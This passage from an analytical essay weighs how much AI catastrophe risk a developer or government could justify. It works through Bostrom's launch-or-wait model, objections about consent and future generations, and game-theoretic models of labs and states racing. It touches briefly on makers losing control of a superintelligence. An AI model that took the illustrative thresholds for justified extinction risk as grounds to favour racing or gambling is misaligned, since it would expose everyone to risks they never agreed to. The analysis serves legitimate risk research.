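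The results about acceleration also assume that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this fails, in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the total hazard over time, X, is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI development resembles this example if companies develop models faster while safety research takes as many years as before.

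Policy may also be far from optimal. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk that the Kuznets curve predicts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing down reduces total risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting. That condition is hard to meet for technology in general, but it seems easier to meet for AI, because a company can gain a lead by spending less time on safety and most of the people at risk have no say.

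Some readers doubt that stopping growth would be so dangerous. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early version of the model, suggested that the hazard would fall nearly to zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Another, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, argued that stagnation might be better if the peak of risk ahead is very high. Both objections are reasonable over any period that a government plans for. At a steady hazard of 0.003% a year, humanity could stagnate for about 14,000 years before its total risk reached the 35% that lies ahead in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that stagnation is fatal over longer periods, but humanity would have a long time to choose a safer route.

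### What a successful AI would have to do

The high thresholds for acceptable AI risk depend on the assumption that successful AI would remove the other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes this true almost by definition, because it assumes an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. A company deciding whether to release its next model can't assume that the model would do this.

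To allow for partial success, let b' be the background risk that remains after the AI succeeds. Building is then worth (1 − p) × (1 − b') × G, and the threshold is

p* = 1 − [(1 − b) × S] / [(1 − b') × G]

With S = 1, G = 1.25 and a background risk of 10% without the AI, the results are:

| Background risk after success | p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |

The last row describes an AI that works as intended but makes the world more dangerous, perhaps by helping terrorists design pathogens or by weakening nuclear deterrence. An incremental model may make the world only very slightly safer. If the model would lower Ord's 7% to 6.3%, an actor who cares only about survival should accept an AI risk of no more than about 0.7%, even if the alternative is never to release it.

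AI may also increase the other dangers before it is capable enough to remove them. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others saw large dangers that had little to do with AI. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if progress is slow.

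Suppose the hazard from engineered pandemics and other causes rises from 0.07% to 0.5% a year because AI tools are widely available. With k at 10%, p*, the largest AI risk worth taking, rises from 0.7% to 4.8%. A company could help create the danger with one model and then correctly cite that danger as a reason to take a larger risk with the next. Its first decision would be the mistake if it weighed that model's benefits against only the direct risks and left out the hazard the model would add for years afterwards.

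### Does waiting make AI safer?

The highest AI risk worth accepting now, p*, depends as much on k, the rate at which AI risk falls, as on h, the hazard from other dangers. With Ord's hazard of 0.07% a year, p* is 0.7% if AI risk falls by 10% a year, 3.4% if it falls by 2%, and 12% if it falls by 0.5%. If waiting doesn't reduce AI risk at all, the actor should build at once, whatever the risk, because waiting only prolongs exposure to the other dangers.

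Estimates of k are mostly guesses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each year of research would remove about one percentage point. On those figures, each year of waiting raises the chance of success by 1% to 2% in relative terms. That is more than ten times Ord's hazard, which would imply that humanity should wait the full 50 years until the risk reaches zero.

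Delay can also make AI more dangerous. As chips get cheaper, more companies and governments can afford to build a superintelligence, and the less wealthy ones may not pay for a safety team. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* calls the surplus of computing power from cheaper chips a hardware overhang. War or severe climate change could also make it harder for countries to agree on safety rules. Anyone who expects AI risk to rise for such reasons has a case for building sooner, even if the other dangers are small. Someone who favors building now because safety research is slow should still check whether more money or better coordination would speed it up, since a higher k lowers p*.

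### Dangers that occur together or exclude each other

If a successful AI would remove the other danger completely, the one-period threshold doesn't depend on whether the two dangers are correlated, because the actor faces the other danger only if it doesn't build the AI and the AI risk only if it does. Correlation matters when the actor can wait, because the same event can raise both the other hazard (h) and the AI risk (p). For example, a war that raises the hazard to 1% a year appears to raise the threshold p* to 9%. But if the war also forces developers to cut their safety tests, and AI risk rises from 5% to 12%, the AI is still too dangerous to deploy.

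Dangers can also exclude each other, which changes how an actor should interpret the evidence for them. *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) considers hostile AI alongside the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all civilizations from spreading through space and so explains why we see no sign of them. An AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space itself, so hostile AI would be a poor explanation for why we see no sign of other civilizations. Miller therefore treats the two dangers as anti-correlated and builds models in which at most one of them threatens humanity. Miller finds that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence for both dangers than if it has convincing evidence for only one.

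A faulty detector shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the filter lies ahead, a 20% chance that AI will be hostile, and a 60% chance of neither. The detector either works perfectly or is broken and always signals both dangers. If it signals only one, it must be working, and that danger is real. If it signals both, it must be broken, since the two dangers can't both be real, and the chance of neither is still 60%.

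This reasoning doesn't apply to most of the dangers that officials cite as reasons to build AI. Engineered pandemics and hostile AI could both be real dangers, and evidence for one doesn't discredit evidence for the other. An actor with good evidence of both should use a higher h and a higher p. The case for building then improves only if the rise in h lifts the threshold above the new level of AI risk.

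## Does the certainty of ordinary death justify a larger AI gamble?

War and engineered pandemics may never happen, but ageing and disease will kill nearly everyone now alive unless medicine improves greatly. Bostrom treats ordinary death as the main background danger. About 170,000 people die every day. A successful superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so someone who would otherwise die within a few decades might accept a large risk to get it.

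The calculation is "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist, not those of the future generations that an AI catastrophe would prevent. Bostrom leaves an impersonal analysis, which would count both, for later work.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

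(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below about 97%. This is the earlier threshold 1 − S/G, with years of life as the measure of value.

For the general formula, let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect 1/m more years, so a life of quality q is worth q/m. Launching is then better than never launching when

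x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life at today's quality, the limit falls to 33%. The 97% limit therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing.

When a commenter described 97% as an "acceptable" risk, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise and that it leaves out many important factors. The most important is the option to wait.

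### Waiting for a safer system

Suppose that the AI risk starts at p0 and falls at a constant rate r as safety research advances. A person's expected years of life from a launch in year t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−r × t)) / m1

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch comes when the AI risk has fallen to

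(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If AI risk falls by 10% each year, r is about 0.105 and this threshold is about 19%. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
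| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before launching AI is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. It is longest when research moves at a moderate pace. If launching carries a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, since the yearly risk of dying during the wait outweighs the small gain in safety.

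These waits are probably too short, because the model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people are young enough to survive the next decade, so most of the deaths come later. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. At that rate, people who face a 20% AI risk that falls by 10% a year should wait roughly ten years rather than the model's eight months.

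### How much are extra centuries worth?

The gain from superintelligence also shrinks if people care less about the distant future or about each additional year of life. Suppose people value each year 3% less than the year before, even after allowing for the chance that they will not live to see it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years in today's terms, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Superintelligence therefore makes life less than twice as valuable, compared with 35 times as valuable without this discount.

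Bostrom models the diminishing value of extra years of life with the power curve used earlier for consumption. With the paper's middle estimate of the curvature, 0.26, a life of x years is worth x^0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, before any discounting.

The table adds these changes one at a time, with AI risk assumed to fall by 10% a year. The second column shows the result from Bostrom's formulas for the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch.

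| Version of the model | Limit, now or never | Wait if risk is 20% | Wait if risk is 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also with life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also with curvature of 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

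The now-or-never limit varies widely, but the risk at launch stays between 15% and 25%. When people can wait, their decision depends mostly on how fast they are dying and how fast AI is getting safer. A larger prize has a limited effect because people would not survive a failed launch to enjoy it.

The curvature of 0.26 may understate people's caution. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. Someone with this curvature would refuse that flip, but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for the same chance to double their remaining lifespan if they survived. The estimate comes from studies of how people value different lengths of life, and it may not describe what they would risk for centuries of extra life.

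In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom describes it, the economist Charles Jones asks how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, and the planner can accept much more total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

As a made-up example, suppose that an AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people start at ten times the subsistence level. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as growth raises utility by more than 1%. On the curve that Growiec and Prettner use, with γ equal to 1, it remains worthwhile for 77 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is 54%. With γ equal to 2, utility is already near its upper limit, so the planner should stop after about one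 year, when the total risk is about 1%.

Longer lives can justify more risk than wealth alone, because an extra year is worth having even when extra consumption is not. If AI brought unlimited wealth and also doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the largest acceptable risk for people now alive with γ equal to 2 would rise from 10% to 55%. A developer who promises cures can therefore defend a much larger gamble than one who promises only wealth, if the cures depend on taking the gamble.

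### A pause once the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the paper does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence. The second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it in their work.

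In one scenario, AGI is five years away and AI risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. During a pause that starts then, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and then 5% and later 2% a year. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half. The table shows the best length for the pause, with the same discounting, quality of life and curvature as in the last version above.

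| Yearly death rate once AGI exists | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Stays at 2.5% | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years | 13.6 years |

A higher background death rate shortens the pause, which raises the AI risk that people should accept. Doubling the death rate has a fairly modest effect. If the AI risk today is 95%, doubling the rate cuts the pause from five years to 1.3 years and raises the risk at launch from about 32% to 38%. If the AI risk today is 50%, doubling the rate changes nothing, because at either rate people should end the pause when the fast research ends.

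Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than fall. Systems close to AGI could spread new bioweapons or help start a major war, while new medicines need years of trials before they save many lives.

Mortality could also fall sharply, which would justify a much longer wait. A commenter objected that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without AGI, even though that estimate could change the conclusion. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that progress has been slow so far. The objection still stands, because ordinary deaths justify the gamble only to the extent that they can't be prevented in a safer way.

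The scenario also suggests hurrying before the pause. If developers could bring AGI forward and today's risk were 20% or 50%, they should skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a guess that safety progress would surge at the start of the pause, and on developers actually stopping. The paper puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so a 1.3-year pause would probably require rivals to pause too.

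Safety tests can improve on a pause of fixed length, because developers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. Bostrom finds that in the scenario where AGI is five years away and developers start out unsure how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In other scenarios, testing shortens the pause. Testing helps only if bad results can delay a launch.

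### A person's survival and humanity's survival

The high level of risk that the paper allows comes mainly from its choice of who has to survive. Under the earlier rule, an actor who cares only about reaching a safe state should launch when AI risk falls to h/(h + k), where h is the yearly risk from other dangers and k is the rate at which AI risk falls each year. If k is 10%, a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying should launch at a risk of 20%. An actor who wants humanity to survive, and who puts the other dangers to humanity at 0.1% a year, should wait until the risk is about 1%. Even the actual death rate of 0.8% a year would give a threshold of about 7%.

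Ordinary death will end each person's life, but it doesn't threaten humanity, because new people are born. An actor who wants to save the people now alive and an actor who wants to protect humanity can therefore agree about every fact and still choose differently. If AI risk is 20% today, the first actor should launch at once and the second should wait about 30 years. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about half of the people now alive would die during that wait, so the second actor's caution has a serious downside too.

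In reply to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds AGI, Bostrom observes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is true of everyone now alive, unless something else defeats ageing, but not of humanity. A government that cites cancer deaths to justify risking extinction therefore also assumes that future generations count for little.

One commenter compared a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97% of people. If survivors would live equally long in both cases, the two launches have equal value in the simplest model, because each person has a 3% chance of living to benefit. But the survivors of the second launch could rebuild, while the first would probably end humanity. Bostrom replied that there may be other moral reasons to distinguish a lottery that deliberately kills people from letting technology advance. His point is fair,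 but it doesn't explain why the end of humanity should add nothing to the loss.

Critics objected most strongly on the point about future generations. One compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who will kill others to stay alive. Bostrom answered that the view may be one part of a more plausible one, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but governments can take a position between these two extremes, and even a little concern for future generations greatly changes how large a gamble is justified.

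Another commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the extinction risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

People now alive may also want humanity to continue. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting years of life misses both wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting but concern for parents favors hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He left the second wish for a separate analysis of existential risk. But the hope that humanity will survive is an interest of people now alive, so it belongs in a calculation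 about them. Concern for parents can't cancel this hope, because the hope extends to people not yet born.

It is hard to say how strongly people want humanity to survive. One commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this.

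### Who gains and who takes the risk

Even among people now alive, the best time to launch differs widely. By the same rule, with k at 10%, someone with ten years left to live should launch at an AI risk of 50%, and someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 14%. An early launch therefore exposes the young to risk mainly for the benefit of the old and the sick.

Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors launching sooner, because they have less to lose and often can't wait as long. The opposite view is that people who have lived about 70 years have already had a full life, so the young have the stronger claim. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth extending mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or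 over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The paper's averages also assume that everyone would receive the treatment. A commenter pointed out that the rich might keep it for themselves. If only 1% of people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy would rise to 53.6 years, and the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to about 25%. Even a gamble within that limit would leave 99% of people worse off, because they would share the risk and get none of the extra years.

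A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Haggstrom argues that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes the paper for never mentioning consent. Bostrom replied to a similar objection from Kulveit that the analysis can inform the decision no matter who should make it, and that the process that decides the outcome probably won't be fully legitimate anyway. His reply is a reason to study the question, but it doesn't give a company permission to take the gamble for everyone else, even if the calculation is correct.

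Haggstrom also fears that policymakers, and Amodei in particular, will use the paper to justify racing ahead, though he gives no example of anyone who has done so. Kulveit made a similar prediction, and Bostrom called it plausible. The paper states that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and it lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as by moving development to less careful countries. Anyone who uses the surgery comparison to argue for speed should also accept the pause before deployment that comes out best in most of the later models.

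## What if the other danger is a rival building the same technology?

For a company or government in a race to build AI, the most immediate danger may be another developer's AI. This looks like a background risk because, as a commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* observed, if one lab stops, others will probably develop advanced AI instead, and a single lab has little power to pause AI worldwide.

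The assumptions behind the theorems on background risk don't hold when the other danger is a rival's AI. The rival may speed up or slow down in response to what the actor does. For example, announcing a new model can make a lab's competitors hurry. The two AI systems may also fail for the same technical reasons, so the dangers are not independent. The rival faces the same decision, and the danger it fears is the actor's AI.

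### "They will build it anyway"

Let q be the chance that a rival builds the AI and causes a catastrophe if the actor holds back. Let p be the chance that the actor's own system causes one, and s the chance that building first stops the rival. Suppose for now that the two failures are independent and that the actor cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Holding back leaves a total risk of q. Building makes it

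p + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × q

which is lower than q only if

s > p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)]

With p at 5% and q at 9%, building lowers the total risk only if s exceeds about 53%. If the rival builds regardless, s is zero and building raises the total risk from 9% to about 13.6%. Taken literally, "they will build it anyway" is a reason to hold back, because a second dangerous system adds to the risk from the first. An actor arguing for building must instead assume that the rival will build if the actor holds back but probably won't if the actor builds first.

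The same formula gives the largest risk worth taking:

p* = sq / (1 − q + sq)

If the rival's technology has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe (q), and building first is certain to stop the rival, a developer can accept a risk of up to 9% from its own technology (p*) without raising the total risk. That limit falls to 4.7% if building first has a 50% chance of stopping the rival (s), and to 2.4% if the chance is 25%. So unless building first is certain to stop the rival, being safer than the rival is not enough to justify it.

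The threshold for s rises further if the actor's entry makes the rival rush. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the rival's risk becomes q' once the actor joins, building lowers the total risk only if s exceeds 1 − (q − p)/[q'(1 − p)].

| Rival's risk after the actor joins | Chance of stopping the rival needed | Total risk if the rival carries on |
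|---|---|---|
| 9% | 53% | 13.6% |
| 12% | 65% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 79% | 24.0% |
| 30% | 86% | 33.5% |

The actor may cut corners as well. If hurrying raises its own risk from 5% to 7% while the rival's stays at 9%, s must exceed 76%.

Shared technical causes can make building look better, because fatal dangers that strike in the same futures add less to the total risk. But they also change what the actor should learn from bad news. If new evidence doubles q to 18% and leaves p at 5%, the required s falls from 53% to 24%. If the evidence instead shows that the technology is twice as dangerous for everyone, p doubles too, and the required s falls only to 51%. Evidence that AI is hard to control is therefore almost no reason to build it first.

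Two labs may also each believe that their own risk is 5% and the other's is 9%. Each then needs more than a 53% chance of stopping the other to justify building. At most one of them can stop the other, so they can't both have that chance, and at least one lab is wrong to build on these grounds.

### When losing is also a loss

Many actors fear a rival's success as well as its accidents. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to build if the actor holds back, and its AI has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, so q is again 9%. If the actor thinks the rival's success would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the expected loss from holding back rises from 9% to about 17% of a catastrophe, and the required s falls from 53% to 26%. If the actor thinks the rival's success would be half as bad, the required s is only about 5%.

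A modest dislike of losing can therefore matter more than the rival's accident risk. An official who says that a rival's AI would be unsafe may be relying on the belief that it would be hostile, and the two beliefs need different evidence.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls a team's dislike of a rival's success "enmity". It runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out values above 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *On extinction risk over time and AI* considers such a case, and accepts a risk of extinction if the alternative is a world tyranny worse than extinction.

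### How competition reduces safety

Armstrong and colleagues model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than lowering safety does.

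The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level slightly has a better chance of beating its rivals. But its AI becomes more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Each team therefore chooses the safety level at which these two effects balance, which is µ/(en), where e is enmity, or full safety if that number is above 1.

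If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. To win, the second team would have to set its safety level below the leader's by at least the size of the lead. It gives up once the leader's safety level falls to the lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety level at 0.3 and takes a 70% risk of disaster.

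The table applies the paper's formulas with µ at 2, so that dropping all precautions is worth half of the full range of capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows capabilities | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk, and extra teams usually raise it. Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a race against many others. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

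The result on information is less robust. Even in this model, publishing everyone's capability can help when enmity is low and cutting corners is very effective. With two teams, enmity at 0.2 and µ at 0.5, publication cuts the risk from 72% to 35%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn they are close cut safety drastically. In their model, public information is safer than private information except in very decisive races, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. The race in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins.

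*Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that an actor who overestimates a rival's capability may put too much into building its own, and so raise the risk.

### Dangerous laggards

Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody always builds the AI immediately. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A state at the top level can deploy without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets minus the level of enmity, and both states lose 1 if there is a disaster.

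In this model, making a technology safer can increase the total risk of disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and a weaker version of the technology, if a state can build one, has a 5% chance of causing disaster. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything until the other catches up, and then both use the weaker version. The total risk is about 4%. If safety research lowers the 21% to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version at once, and the total risk rises to about 17%. Further safety improvements lower the risk, because the states are already deploying the most dangerous version.

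Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be more or less dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity between the rivals is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger grows when it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard's technology might win, the laggard gambles. The danger then falls when it catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely. Leaders may also take more risk, to end the race before a desperate laggard causes a disaster.

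These results come from the safest equilibrium in each case, so real rivals could do worse. They also depend on a risk-free top level, though Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns without one.

### How much faster do rivals go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A slower lab has more time for safety research before it reaches each level of capability, but the world also spends longer exposed to powerful AI. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

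| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan calculates that when three labs are racing, a month's delay is worthwhile for one of them only if it lowers the cumulative danger by at least 8.3%. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest, a reduction of 0.25% is enough. Most of the gap arises because one lab can improve its chance of winning the prize by going faster, but the labs can't all do so at once. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

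In the main version of Gan's model, the risk rises from 53% to 75% when a third lab joins two that are already racing. The increase comes entirely from all three labs going faster, because adding a lab creates no danger if the pace stays the same. A careful developer that joined the race would have to make up for this increase with its own safety record. The model doesn't include such differences between labs.

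If one lab slows down on its own, it reduces the risk much less than a rule covering every lab would, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Safety requirements that don't limit speed also have a weak effect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would race faster.

These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three labs race at that speed. The unlimited common rule would also cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, close to a complete halt. The 12-month rule is easier to imagine but still leaves a 47% risk.

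### A prisoner's dilemma or a lack of trust?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Trust doesn't help, because each side would still race even if it were sure the other wouldn't.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In the paper's example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do the same. If racing alone gave 12 points instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma,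 and each side would do better by racing even if it were certain the other would hold back. Which game describes the race therefore depends on whether racing alone is better for a state than nobody racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing to make their AI completely safe. Suppose the states are equally capable, and a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. With the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6 and a trust dilemma when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races.

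The trust each state needs in the other falls quickly as C rises. If C is 2, each state should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 79% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 48% if C is 3, and to about 13% if C is 6. A government that counts extinction as only slightly worse than defeat will therefore find cooperation fragile, even when both sides would prefer it.

Roussel and colleagues probably make pausing look too attractive. If both states pause in their model, one of them still wins the prize safely. A real moratorium might delay the prize for decades, or prevent anyone from getting it.

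*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern between two companies that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the leading AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

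In the simplest version, the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The companies can't sustain a safe pace if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is the profit growth they lose by slowing together. Endless racing is no longer an equilibrium if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is the growth one company loses by slowing alone. Between these values, both racing and restraint are possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

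Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, companies keep holding back only if new models become public soon enough. Openness helps here, unlike in most cases that Armstrong and colleagues study, because rivals can respond to what they see.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker result that a rival can make it worthwhile to launch an AI that would otherwise be too dangerous. Suppose that launching costs 10, the AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each side 1,000, and the first to launch takes the whole prize. Without a rival, launching is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 63. But if a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous AI, the actor faces the same expected loss of 50 either way, so launching first is worthwhile once the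 prize exceeds about 10.5. If the catastrophe would cost each side 2,000, the first threshold rises to 116 and the second doesn't change. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

The cancellation is correct, but it assumes that the rival will launch if the actor doesn't. In the terms used earlier, p equals q and s is 100%, so building first leaves the total risk unchanged. If both sides could wait, the cost of a catastrophe would affect their decisions again. Tan acknowledges this difference from a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organization RAND, in which states choose before the race begins. In their model, cooperation can be stable if the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The more firmly both sides believe the race is already unstoppable, the closer they come to Tan's case.

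Tan also shows that sharing the prize can help. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the side that launches second gets about 45% of the prize. Hostile states would find it hard to make a credible promise to transfer that much.

### Stopping the race or keeping the lead

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence, and they address people who think it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they say, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and rapid progress would leave them little time to prevent that. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

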